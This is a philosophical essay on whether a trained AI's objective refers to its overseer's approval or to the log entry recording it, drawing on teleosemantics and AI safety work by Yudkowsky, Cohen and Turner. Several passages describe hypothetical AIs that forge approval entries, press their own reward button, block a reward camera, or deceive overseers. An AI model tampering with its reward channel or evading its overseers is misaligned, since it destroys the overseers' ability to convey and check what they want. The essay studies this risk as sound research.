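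Most of these theories can exclude the disjunction when the unwanted cause is weak. In Roche and Sober's example, X always produces the state, while Y produces it only about 15% of the time. "X or Y" then produces it about 33% of the time, so X alone is the better candidate.

Most of them can't exclude the log. If S made Ada's approval certain, it would make the entry certain too. Approval does raise the probability of S, but so does every other link. And any theory that asks which cause does most for S will choose the log, by the equation above. (Asking which cause makes S most probable and asking which raises its probability most always gives the same answer, because S starts from the same probability each time, although Roche and Sober count these as two theories.)

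Roche and Sober then combined the seven theories in every possible way, joining their conditions with "and" or with "or", but none of the 240 resulting theories solved both problems. With "and", approval has to meet every condition, and it always fails at least one of them in one test or the other. With "or", whenever one condition lets approval in, that condition or another also lets in a rival. Replacing confirmation with the standard statistical measure of correlation doesn't help, and neither does a theory they built from mutual information, the measure in the last column of the first table. By a theorem of information theory, S can't carry more information about a further link than about a nearer one that screens it off.

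The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state's content is fixed during a learning period, when the state occurs only if the right condition holds. Errors become possible once learning is over. An AI's developers could arrange such a period by locking up the cat, checking the disk and confirming each approval with Ada until training ended. But S would still have guaranteed a keypress and an entry throughout training as well as her approval, so the proposal has the same weakness as the appeal to normal conditions.

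### When the most probable cause is the person

One theory in the table can exclude the log. On this theory, S is about the cause that is most probable given that S has occurred. In the example Roche and Sober constructed, that probability is 0.637 for the earlier link, 0.676 for the middle link and 0.632 for the nearest one.

A similar case could arise in the archive. Suppose Ada approves 90 letters in 100 but remembers to press the key for 60 of them. The log records each keypress, and every entry sets S. A fault also sets S for half of the 40 letters without an entry. S then occurs 80 times: 60 times with an entry, 15 times when Ada approved the letter but forgot the key, and 5 times when she rejected it. Given S, the probability that Ada approved is 75/80, or 0.94, and the probability of an entry is 60/80, or 0.75. If a third of the letters she approves contain mistakes, and so do all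 those she rejects, the probability that the letter is accurate is about 0.63. On this theory, S is therefore about Ada's judgement rather than the log entry or the letter's accuracy.

But the uncorrected theory picks her judgement only because she approves so many letters. S raises the probability of her judgement by just 0.04, from 0.90 to 0.94, whereas it raises the probability of an entry by 0.15. A theory that corrects for how common each cause is therefore picks the log again. On the earlier figures, where all the links were equally common, even the uncorrected theory picks the log.

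The uncorrected theory also fails the disjunction test, for the reason Fodor gave in 1984. Given S, "Ada approved or the cat stepped on the key" is always more probable than "Ada approved" alone.

Roche and Sober found a measure that passes both tests. It squares the probabilities before subtracting, so X scores P(X | S)² − P(X)². In their distality example, the middle link scores 0.393 and the nearest link scores 0.377. They don't endorse the measure, because they see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction test, in which each of the two causes makes the state more probable, as Ada and the cat both do, because the disjunction then always scores highest. The measure doesn't help in the archive either, since the log scores highest on both sets of figures above. Roche and Sober take the measure as a sign that some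 better theory of this kind might exist.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, are more pessimistic. They discuss a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity correlates strongly with faces, but it should correlate even more strongly with earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. A theory based on the strongest statistical link would then imply that the region represents the thalamus.

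They also think that such theories give the wrong answer when errors are common. Some harmless droneflies have evolved to look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If the droneflies came to look more like typical bees than the bees themselves did, they would set off the predator's inner alarm more reliably. The alarm would still seem to mean "bee", or at least "dangerous animal", because otherwise we couldn't explain why predators leave harmless food alone. The same problem arises with the cat. When it steps on the key, the key always goes down, so the probability of S is 0.980. When Ada approves, the probability is only 0.932, because she sometimes fails to press the key. If S is about whichever of the two makes it more probable, then S is about the cat.

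Artiga and Sebastián add that if content depended on how common things are, killing some bees could change what a frog's mental state means. They suggest that a state might have the *function* of representing something distant, even though its statistical ties to something nearby are stronger. They admit that the statistics might then add little to the explanation.

### Pointing with a button

An AI's training data are statistics of the same kind. Each letter Ada judges gives the AI a labeled example, and the AI has to work out what the labels track. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argued that in a capable enough system, the best account of the labels will always be about the button that produces them.

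His example resembles Arbital's case of the apricot on a plate, except that the AI now learns from the button what counts as success. One person puts various objects on a pedestal, and another presses the button when they see a strawberry there. The developers want to pick out the strawberry, but they can do so only through the second person's judgement and button presses. Several concepts could fit these labels: a strawberry, something from a strawberry farm, something that makes the second person think of a strawberry, or anything that gets the button pressed.

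One day she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor the way she recognises them can explain that label, so to predict the labels as well as possible, the AI has to allow for banana peels on the floor. The concept "strawberry" can't cover them. A concept from further down the chain, "whatever gets the button pressed", covers them without any addition, and it also covers strawberries if they make her press the button.

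The archive figures follow the same pattern. Over 1,000 letters, predicting S from Ada's judgement would produce about 68 errors, predicting it from the key about 20, and predicting it from the log about 10.

This advantage exists only for a system that knows something about the later links. If Ada's finger slips at random and the AI sees only the letters and their labels, no concept can predict the slips, so "Ada approves" predicts the labels as well as "Ada presses the key". "Ada presses the key" predicts them better once the AI can observe something that goes with the slips, such as the time of day or the noise of a cat. Yudkowsky's claim includes this condition, which he treats as a separate danger. An AI could learn the concept of a strawberry correctly during development, then move to a better-fitting concept once it understands the people who label them.

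An AI that wasn't sure which concept was right might try an experiment. It could make a plastic strawberry that fools the second person, or press the button itself when she sees no strawberry. Both would earn a positive label, and the second would be evidence for the button. Likewise, if Ada's AI writes "approved" into the log beside a bad transcription, it will find that S follows. That correctly shows what sets S, but the experiment has interfered with the channel that was supposed to carry Ada's opinion. Hiring someone to overrule false labels doesn't solve this, because the AI could deceive or bypass that person as well.

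Ada's case is harder than the strawberry case in one way. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look past the person to the fruit, which corresponds to an accurate letter. Here the target is Ada's judgement, which lies between the letter and the log. When she overlooks a misread date, the label fits "Ada approves" but not "the letter is accurate". When her finger slips or the disk fails, the label fits "the log reads 'approved'" but not "Ada approves". To single out her judgement, the data would have to include her errors of judgement but no recording errors. Without recording errors, though, nothing in the data would separate her judgement from the key or the log.

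### Simplicity, limits and questions

A preference for simple concepts might initially favour the intended one, but if the AI can observe every link, enough data will outweigh that preference. "Strawberry" looks much simpler than "whatever gets the button pressed", which involves eyes, hands and banana peels. In a standard formal version of the preference, each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its initial probability. On the figures above, S carries about 0.28 bits more information about the log than about Ada's judgement. After 1,000 letters, this difference would offset about 277 extra bits in the description of the log hypothesis, and the total would keep growing.

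If slips and faults never occur, the data don't weaken the preference for simplicity, so the result depends on which objective is simpler. That may not be the one about Ada, since "the transcription matches the original" is probably simpler than any description of how one archivist judges transcriptions. A strong preference for simplicity could therefore produce an objective about the letter rather than about Ada, though her developers might welcome that.

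A stricter approach would limit what the concept may contain. Yudkowsky considers requiring the AI to learn a direct relation between the object and the label that doesn't depend on a model of the person or the button. He worries that the AI might still learn a property of the object so complicated that it amounts to a model of how the person reacts. A plastic strawberry could have this property too.

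Yudkowsky doesn't think this is hopeless. A learning algorithm might detect when a concept of the object starts to include facts about the person, or developers might cap the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough. He suggests trying such ideas in a toy setting, with a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can press. A rule against modelling people would exclude too much in Ada's case, because her AI needs a model of how she judges letters. Developers would instead have to keep how she presses keys out of the concept the AI aims at.

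The AI could also avoid the trouble with experiments by describing a forged approval to Ada and asking whether it would count, instead of forging one to see what happens. Her answer still arrives through a keyboard and a file, so it helps only if the AI treats it as evidence of what she meant. An AI that already aimed at the log wouldn't use it that way. And Ada can rule out only the possibilities that the AI thinks of and describes fairly.

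Yudkowsky's remaining suggestion is to keep the AI's plans close to the successes it saw in training, for example by having it buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Ada's AI would then seek approval only by transcribing letters as it did before. This could prevent forgery even if the objective were about the log, so it makes the question of reference less urgent but doesn't answer it.

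### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

The problem arises even without mistaken labels. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They found that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

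Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He described a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. Both fit every past reward perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. Cohen took the terms from philosophers' problem of distal content.

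To find out which is right, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper. According to a summary of the research in The Conversation, past rewards would then no longer all match the number on the box, and the agent would maximise the number the camera records. For Ada's AI, the equivalent test would be forging an entry.

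This argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its rewards, that it understands when an uncertainty is worth resolving, and that it would give up little by running the experiment. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and he notes that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards would have little reason to experiment.

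The assumption that matters most for reference is that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis. Cohen thinks a chess program would have one, because "winning at chess brings reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. An agent that does practical work needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Ada's AI would resemble the chess program if it saw only scanned letters, but if it also managed her files, it would already have a model of the log.

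One of the podcast's hosts suggested deliberately blocking the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would need a channel too, such as a button, and the proximal hypothesis could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". If Ada's developers cancelled every entry the cat made, the AI could likewise learn to aim for entries that nobody cancels. But each exception makes the proximal hypothesis slightly more complex, and Cohen wants researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could make the agent favor the rival hypothesis.

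### Predicting an approval and pursuing one

The evidence so far concerns what best predicts S, which need not be what the AI pursues. An insurer can predict burglaries without wanting them to happen. Similarly, Ada's AI could predict every log entry, including the ones the cat makes, and still aim only at her approval.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes it as common practice to train a network to predict which of two behaviours a person will choose, then infer a reward function from that network. The network has to account for the person's mistakes if they follow a pattern, but the reward function doesn't. Suppose the network predicts Ada's keypresses partly from the quality she sees in a letter and partly from how tired she is. The developers could build the reward function from the first part alone. Someone would still have to decide which part is her judgement, because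 the labels record only her keypresses.

Yudkowsky's example has no such gap, because the concept the AI learns from the labels is also its goal. In Cohen's, the agent is designed to choose actions that maximise reward, so its hypothesis about where reward comes from determines what it tries to do.

One of the hosts questioned that design, citing the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward isn't what a trained system is trying to get. On this view, reward only determines which behaviours survive training, much as a breeder might choose the best of ten dogs without the dogs learning that there was a prize. Cohen answered with an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing, and he sees no real difference between that and trying to maximise reward. His answer is convincing for agents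 that must discover their task from rewards while they work. But Ada's AI might learn from her approvals for a year and then transcribe letters without receiving any more, and it could do that job well without any hypothesis about where approvals come from.

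## What does training select an objective to be about?

Approvals shape an AI's habits even if it has no hypothesis about where the approvals come from. Over that year, the habits that brought approvals grew stronger and others faded. Some philosophers think this kind of history determines what a state is about. They ask what the state is for, as well as what tends to cause it.

### Selected functions

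A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because pumping helped earlier animals survive, while the noise did nothing for them. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why selection preserved hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has this function, which is why we can call it defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it.

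Selection can give a thing a function that it rarely carries out and that nobody intended. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, though fertilisation is what they are for. Because a selected function sets a standard that most cases may fail to meet, it avoids the earlier difficulty about whether "normal" conditions are the usual ones.

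Teleosemantic theories base content on such functions. If S's function is to occur when Ada approves a letter, S fails at that function when the cat sets it off, and is then false. Although the cat can cause S, nothing the cat does explains why S exists.

Many of these philosophers accept that learning can create functions too, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends the idea to neural networks. Training keeps the combinations of weights (the numerical strengths of a network's connections) that have the right effects and changes the others. Butlin compares the network to a population of organisms and its features to traits that spread or die out. Later selection can also change a function. The ancestors of penguins flew, but penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. Similarly, a state that an AI acquired while learning to read old handwriting could gain a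 new function during a year with Ada.

### What the frog's signal is about

The causal and statistical theories are based on what produces S. Chalmers contrasts them with theories based on use, in which a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it leads to are directed at. The philosopher Ruth Millikan combined use with selection in 1984. In her theory, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers.

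Both can be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and the mechanism that controls the tongue responds by snapping at it. Millikan's theory gives the signal's content in three steps:

1. The function of the snapping mechanism is to provide food, because that is how earlier mechanisms of this kind helped frogs survive.
2. The occasions that matter are the ones on which snapping did feed a frog, and so helped to preserve the mechanism.
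3. On those occasions there was food where the frog snapped, which explains why snapping worked.

The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it is false when the frog snaps at a speck of dirt.

Light from the fly and an image on the retina were also present on every one of those occasions. They help explain how the signal arose, but they don't feed the frog. The food explains why acting on the signal was worthwhile. This gives us what correlation could not, a principled reason to prefer a distant cause to a near one.

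On this theory, a signal can also keep its meaning when most of its uses are mistaken. Papineau imagines monkeys that give their "eagle" call for so many clouds and aeroplanes that most of the calls are false. A monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud, so the call survived because of the few times there was an eagle, and it therefore means "eagle". By the same reasoning, S could be about Ada's approval even if the cat produced most of the entries.

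A harder objection is that the theory makes content too specific. A fly that carries a disease doesn't benefit a frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is standing nearby, so the theory seems to imply that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that a frog's visual system can't have the function of tracking infections, because nothing that reaches its eye carries information about them. The archive raises a similar question, because an approval reaches the AI only if the disk is sound. If a faulty disk leaves no trace in the entries, then by Millikan's reasoning the content of S doesn't include the state of the disk.

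### What a desire is for

The frog's signal is a kind of report, whereas an objective is more like a desire, and Papineau's theory starts with desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect for which past selection favoured it. This effect made our ancestors fitter if evolution did the selecting, or rewarded us in the recent past if learning did. The theory then uses desires to explain the content of beliefs. When hunger and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip satisfy the hunger.

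On the causal theories, the AI's aim gets its content from the AI's record of approval. On Papineau's theory, the record would instead get its content from the aim.

Some desires have no history of success, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia. Papineau could answer that new desires recombine concepts that already have content from older desires, though according to the encyclopedia he would need to spell this out. The same answer would also cover an AI that seeks Ada's approval for a letter in a script that never came up in training.

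A more serious problem is that a successful desire has a series of effects. A desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to nutrients in the blood, and eventually to fitness. Selection depended on all of them. Papineau's solution is to look for a component's *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we treat it as a single part of a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump. Circulating oxygen is a further function that it shares with the lungs, so the heart may still be performing its specific function if the lungs fail. Likewise, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach isn't working.

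This rule has an interesting consequence for Ada's AI. S comes at the end of the approval chain, so from its position the log is near and Ada is far away. An aim comes at the start of a longer chain:

aim → transcription → J → H → K → L → S → changed weights

From here, Ada's judgement comes before the log entry. If she approves a letter and the disk then loses her approval, the failure lies in the disk, much as a failure to digest food lies in the stomach. Papineau's rule would then exclude the log and the change in weights from the aim's content, just as it excludes nutrients and fitness from the content of a desire for food.

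The rule may pick out too early an effect. If Ada rejects a perfectly accurate letter, the aim may still have done its job, which would make accuracy its content. One way to decide is to look at everything the aim controls. Suppose it makes the AI read carefully and also use the layout that Ada likes. The layout doesn't make a letter more accurate, so the earliest effect that both habits share is her approval. If training had also rewarded the AI for writing directly to the log, the earliest effect shared by all three habits would be the entry. Papineau doesn't discuss such cases, and philosophers dispute whether specific functions settle a desire's content even in people. Still, applied this way, his rule makes the aim's content depend on which ways of getting an entry were rewarded during training, and developers could investigate that.

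### What feeds a network

The frog argument depended on what feeds the frog. To apply it to training, we need to know what in training corresponds to food.

| | Frog | Ada's AI |
|---|---|---|
| The distant thing without the signal | A fly blunders into its mouth unseen, and feeds it | Ada approves of a letter over lunch, and no weights change |
| The signal without the distant thing | An image of a fly falls on its retina, and doesn't feed it | The cat makes an "approved" entry, and the weights change |

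The two columns are opposites because the fly nourishes the frog even without an image, whereas the log entry changes the network even without Ada's approval. So the reasoning that made the frog's signal about something distant, the fly, seems to make the AI's aim about something nearby, the log entry.

The mathematics of training makes this vivid. Butlin describes Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning that a system called DQN used to reach human-level play on Atari video games. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how much total reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

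error = *R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the AI can't read a place name and asks Ada about it. Asking earns no approval in itself, so *R* is 0. If the AI valued asking at 0.3, now values its best next step at 0.9 because it has her answer, and uses a discount factor of 0.95, the error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.555, so the estimated value of asking rises. This is how credit for an eventual approval passes back to the steps that led to it. But all the credit comes from *R*, which the system reads from the log, and no term in the equation stands for Ada.

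Butlin uses this method to distinguish functions from goals. A heart has a function but no goals, and so does AlexNet, a network trained to label images using correctly labelled examples. AlexNet's outputs had no effect on which image came next, whereas a reinforcement learner's outputs affect the inputs it receives next. Its training takes account of this effect, so it learns to do some things for the sake of later rewards, which Butlin thinks is necessary for having a goal.

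So whether Ada's AI has a goal depends on how its work is arranged. Butlin argues that most systems that solve "bandit" problems have no goals. In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses among options, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. An AI that received a series of unrelated letters, and whose training scored each finished letter on its own, would be in much the same position. An AI that learned to ask questions now to win approval later would have a goal, and would keep it after training stopped. A second network that learned only to copy that AI's outputs would have no goal, even if it behaved identically.

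Butlin explains the behaviour of a system with a goal by how that behaviour contributes to greater reward, which again suggests that the goal is about the signal. But he aims to say which systems are agents, and he offers no theory of what their states represent. There are also several ways to resist the conclusion that the AI's goal is about the log.

### Why the entries were worth using

Millikan's theory appeals to the normal explanation of success, so someone who thinks the objective is about Ada could reply that the normal explanation of the AI's success includes her judgement. Careful transcriptions earned entries because she approved of them.

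On the figures used earlier, Ada approves half the letters. Out of 1,000 letters, the log would show about 500 approvals, roughly 470 for letters she approved and 30 for letters she rejected. Each of the 30 false approvals changes the weights as much as a true one does. In the monkeys' case, by contrast, a false alarm gains the monkey nothing, so it can't help explain why the call has survived.

Random slips and faults may explain very little about the finished system. A letter that Ada approves has a 94% chance of getting an "approved" entry, and a letter that she rejects has a 6% chance. Training makes the AI more careful because of this gap, which exists only because of her judgement, so any explanation of why the AI became careful has to mention Ada. The slips and faults reward careful and careless work alike, so on average they don't push the AI towards either.

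The explanation must also mention the log, because Ada's judgement made a difference only through it. The frog's retinal images were just as necessary, since earlier frogs couldn't have caught flies without them. They were ruled out as what the frog represents because an image without a fly was no use to the frog. A log entry without an approval still counts in training, so this reply brings Ada into the explanation without removing the log.

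The reply also depends on what happened during training. If the cat usually sat on the key while a long letter was on the screen, the AI would learn to write long letters, and Ada's judgement would not explain why. If the AI once forged an entry and the entry counted, Ada would not be part of the explanation for why it forged another.

The defender could instead appeal to the reason the training process uses the log. The developers chose it because its entries follow Ada's opinions, and they would have replaced it if the entries didn't. On this view, the consumer of S is the learning algorithm, whose function is to make the AI satisfy Ada. The algorithm can do this in the intended way only if S corresponds to her approval, so S is about her approval. This is a good argument about the content of the record, but a weaker one about the aim that the algorithm produces. Evolution may have given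 us a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were nourishing, but a child who learns to want a particular cake needn't want nourishment.

Developers also select among finished systems. Suppose they train 20 versions of the AI, show Ada some transcriptions from each, and install the version whose work she likes best. This selection doesn't use the log, and a version that filled the log with forged approvals for bad letters would probably lose. Choosing one of 20 versions can convey at most about 4.3 bits of information about what Ada wants, whereas 1,000 yes-or-no entries can convey up to 1,000 bits. A few bits can still matter a lot if they eliminate every version that forges. But Ada can reject only the versions whose work looks worse to her. If two versions produce the same letters during the trial and only one would forge entries later, her choice can't favour the one that wouldn't. A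 selected function that depends on her choice will therefore be no more specific than the differences she could see.

### Rewards, red things and snorf

Another reply is that even if log entries do all the selecting, the AI's goal need not be about them. This argument, which came up in Cohen's podcast interview, is from Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. One of his examples is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Ada's AI would be a reward optimizer if it preferred a bad letter with an "approved" entry to a good letter without one, but it could earn thousands of approvals without ever having this preference.

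The essay *two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent acts to bring about and the measure of success that shapes its learning. Once training stops, only the first still operates. People keep learning while they act, so both operate at once in us, which makes them easy to confuse.

In 2023, Turner added a note restricting his argument to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it learn a model of its environment. He has also become less confident that training won't produce reward optimizers. In 2022 he reasoned that a system's main values would form before it knew anything about reward. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency they already have to pursue it.

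Philosophers also have an example of a state that is selected for one thing but seems to be about another. In a 1992 story by Paul Pietroski, predators called snorf hunt creatures called kimu in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one of the colour-blind kimu an inner state, B, that red things cause. Its descendants enjoy B, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf.

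On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf nearby, because acting on B helped the kimu when that was true. Pietroski thinks B plainly means "red". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests testing this by planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf, which the kimu will then rush to join. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one.

In the archive, log entries correspond to escaping from the snorf, and some feature of the letters corresponds to red. Suppose the AI has learned to make each line match the handwriting stroke by stroke, because letters like that earned entries. If the developers disconnect the log, the AI will keep matching strokes, just as the kimu keep approaching red things. Pietroski would then say that the AI's aim has always been about the match, not the entries.

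Defenders of Millikan have several answers. Millikan herself accepts the result and insists that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Carolyn Price argues that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Papineau thinks what B represents depends on how much else the kimu can do. If B triggers only this one response, it is natural to read it as a sign of safety. But if the kimu also used their colour vision to find apples and avoid blood, reading B as "red" would suit all of these purposes better.

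Papineau's answer suggests that an AI's representations are less likely to be about the log if the AI uses them for many things. If an AI used its reading of a letter to answer visitors' questions and compile an index, as well as to earn approvals, it would need that reading to be about what the letter says. But the reading would then be about the letter rather than Ada. To represent her judgement in the same way, the AI would need several uses for knowing what she thinks, such as deciding which letters to show her first. Karen Neander's theory looks at the causes that a sensory system was selected to respond to. It also implies that the kimu represents red, and it applies to Ada only if the AI can detect her.

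The kimu also show how poorly a state's content can predict behaviour. Someone who knew only that B meant "no snorf" would not expect the kimu to run towards a flag surrounded by snorf. Similarly, an AI whose history made its aim about log entries might still transcribe faithfully with the log switched off, and one whose history made its aim about Ada might still forge.

Donald Davidson imagined that particles colliding by chance in a swamp formed an exact replica of him, called Swampman. On standard teleosemantic theories, Swampman's states have no functions and so no content, although Davidson's friends couldn't tell the two apart. Suppose that developers train two identical networks on identical log entries. Ada's judgement produced the entries for the first network, and a random-number generator happened to produce the same entries for the second. The networks end up with the same weights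 and will behave identically in every situation. If only the first has an aim about Ada, then having such an aim makes no difference to what an AI does.

Some defenders of teleosemantics reply that content depends on history, just as being someone's offspring does, whatever our intuitions about Swampman. That is a reasonable position on what content is, but it makes content less useful for working out whether an AI will forge entries. Landau and Keren, who applied these theories to machine learning in July 2026, favour Shea's version, which relaxes the demand for an evolutionary past. They add that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. A theory that gives more weight to present use will treat the two networks more alike.

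### When approval and entry always occur together

Fodor thought that selection could not determine what a mental state is about. In his example, a frog lives where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies helped the frog survive exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things did, so we can describe the function of its visual system either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, then the theory relies on an interpreter, which it was supposed to do without.

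Papineau replies that content depends on what makes the frog's behaviour succeed, and a frog that catches a speck of dirt gains nothing. Even where there are no specks of dirt, frogs seem to have survived because their prey was nutritious and not because it was dark.

This reply relies on the difference between a property that contributed to selection and one that was merely present. Ada's judgement and the log entry both contributed, so a closer parallel is a case that Neander discusses, in which some antelopes inherit an altered form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so they are better fed and have more offspring. The altered haemoglobin spreads because of all these effects, so all of them seem to belong to its function. Training likewise favoured careful transcription because it led to Ada's approval, a keypress,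 a log entry and a change in the weights. These would always occur together if the equipment were perfect, but the problem would remain even if some of them sometimes occurred without the others.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin draw a broader conclusion from Fodor's objection. They argue that because an explanation by selection holds however we describe the thing selected, it can't tell us under which description a mind represents that thing. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, answer that a theory of content doesn't need to identify such a description. They follow Millikan, who does without these descriptions. If Ada is also the archive's founder, we needn't decide whether the AI aims to satisfy Ada or the founder, since they are one person. This is a fair answer to Hutto and Myin, but it doesn't settle the question about the log. Ada's judgement and the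 log entry are separate events, so a theory that doesn't determine which one the AI's aim refers to is incomplete.

### A lesson and its teacher

Fodor had a different objection to Dretske's proposal that a training period fixes content. Dretske has to explain what makes the period a lesson about Ada's approval rather than about the entries that came with it. A naturalistic account can't give the obvious answer, that the teacher means to teach her approval, because that appeals to someone's intention.

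This objection is serious for a theory of the human mind, but less so for Ada's AI, which has real teachers whose thoughts already have content. If philosophers can explain those thoughts in some other way, using them to explain what the AI's states mean isn't circular. We explain what road signs mean in the same way. Even Shea, whose theory relies mainly on evolution and learning, allows that some representations get their functions from design.

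Accepting derived content has two advantages. It gives the developers a standard by which a forged entry is a failure, even if the entry serves the AI's habits well. It also distinguishes Ada's judgement from the log even if the two always agreed in training, because an intention can be about one of two things that always occur together without being about the other.

But the objective's content will be only as clear as the intention behind it. One developer may have wanted accurate letters, another may have wanted a satisfied archivist, and their employer may have wanted Ada to renew her subscription. If they never considered what should happen when these conflict, their intentions don't determine what the objective is about either.

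An example in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) shows how what a teacher intends can differ from what training rewards. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is, and she asks what *makes* it mean that. Part of the answer is how the network learned. Its programmers adjusted it until its scores on millions of old cases came close to the scores human assessors had given. Suppose the assessors had marked people down for living in a certain district, though people there repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. A network that did the same would be doing what training had rewarded, but its scores would be wrong by the standard the bank intended.

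We can therefore say that SmartCredit's scores are *supposed* to be about creditworthiness, and that Ada's AI is supposed to aim at her approval. This answers Fodor's objection by giving up the attempt to explain the AI's content without minds. We still don't know whether the training worked. A child can learn something other than what the teacher intended, and a good teacher checks by giving the child new cases. Developers can test an AI the same way, but then the evidence about its aim is its behaviour in those cases, not their intentions.

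### Human feedback and language models

Large language models make the question more pressing, because most of their training doesn't involve anyone like Ada. They first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge quantities of text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a highly intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate either of them. Its messages about coconuts mean something to the castaways, but because the octopus has never come across a coconut, they don't seem to mean anything on their own.

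Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can avoid the octopus's problem. The model's internal states must carry information about the world through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Both conditions are familiar from teleosemantics. Text written by people who have seen coconuts can supply the information. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to require nothing beyond text.

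Their main answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their view that this training requires the model to make its answers match how things are, and so may give it functions that involve the world. They suggest that a prompt with worked examples might also do this temporarily, by setting a standard of correctness other than the most likely next word. Cameras and bodies are not necessary for such functions, nor are they sufficient, since a model that processes images could still lack them.

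This fits well with Butlin's account. He denies that a model trained only to predict the next word has goals, since its outputs during training don't affect its next inputs. He mentions human feedback as a way reinforcement learning can add to such a model. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that a reinforcement learner may even act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead.

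More recent work takes the same approach but has not reached agreement. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows Shea in using the training process to determine what makes a model's output a success or a failure. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the direct connection between representations and things in the world is what matters, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

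Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a function that reaches beyond text could be about any of several things. Developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices between answers, then use its scores to adjust the language model's weights. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The date affects what a careful rater believes, that belief affects which answer the rater prefers, and many such preferences shape the scores. If the raters look up the date, a correct answer will tend to score well, and we could say that training selects for accuracy, for the raters' approval or for the score. If they can't look it up, training will favour a convincing wrong date as strongly as the right one, because both will get the same score.

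## Do several channels to one person make the objective about the person?

The score in the bridge example is a single channel, like Ada's log. In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to be wrong about it. He thought creatures with several ways, and the ability to learn new ones, could have that capacity. Ada might likewise use several channels, giving her verdict by key, voice, gesture and later correction.

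### The bacterium and the magnet

Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby will make them swim up to their deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for a natural case of error, and this seems to be one if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local field, which they still do correctly. Selection can't determine which function they have, because the magnets indicate the water only by indicating the field.

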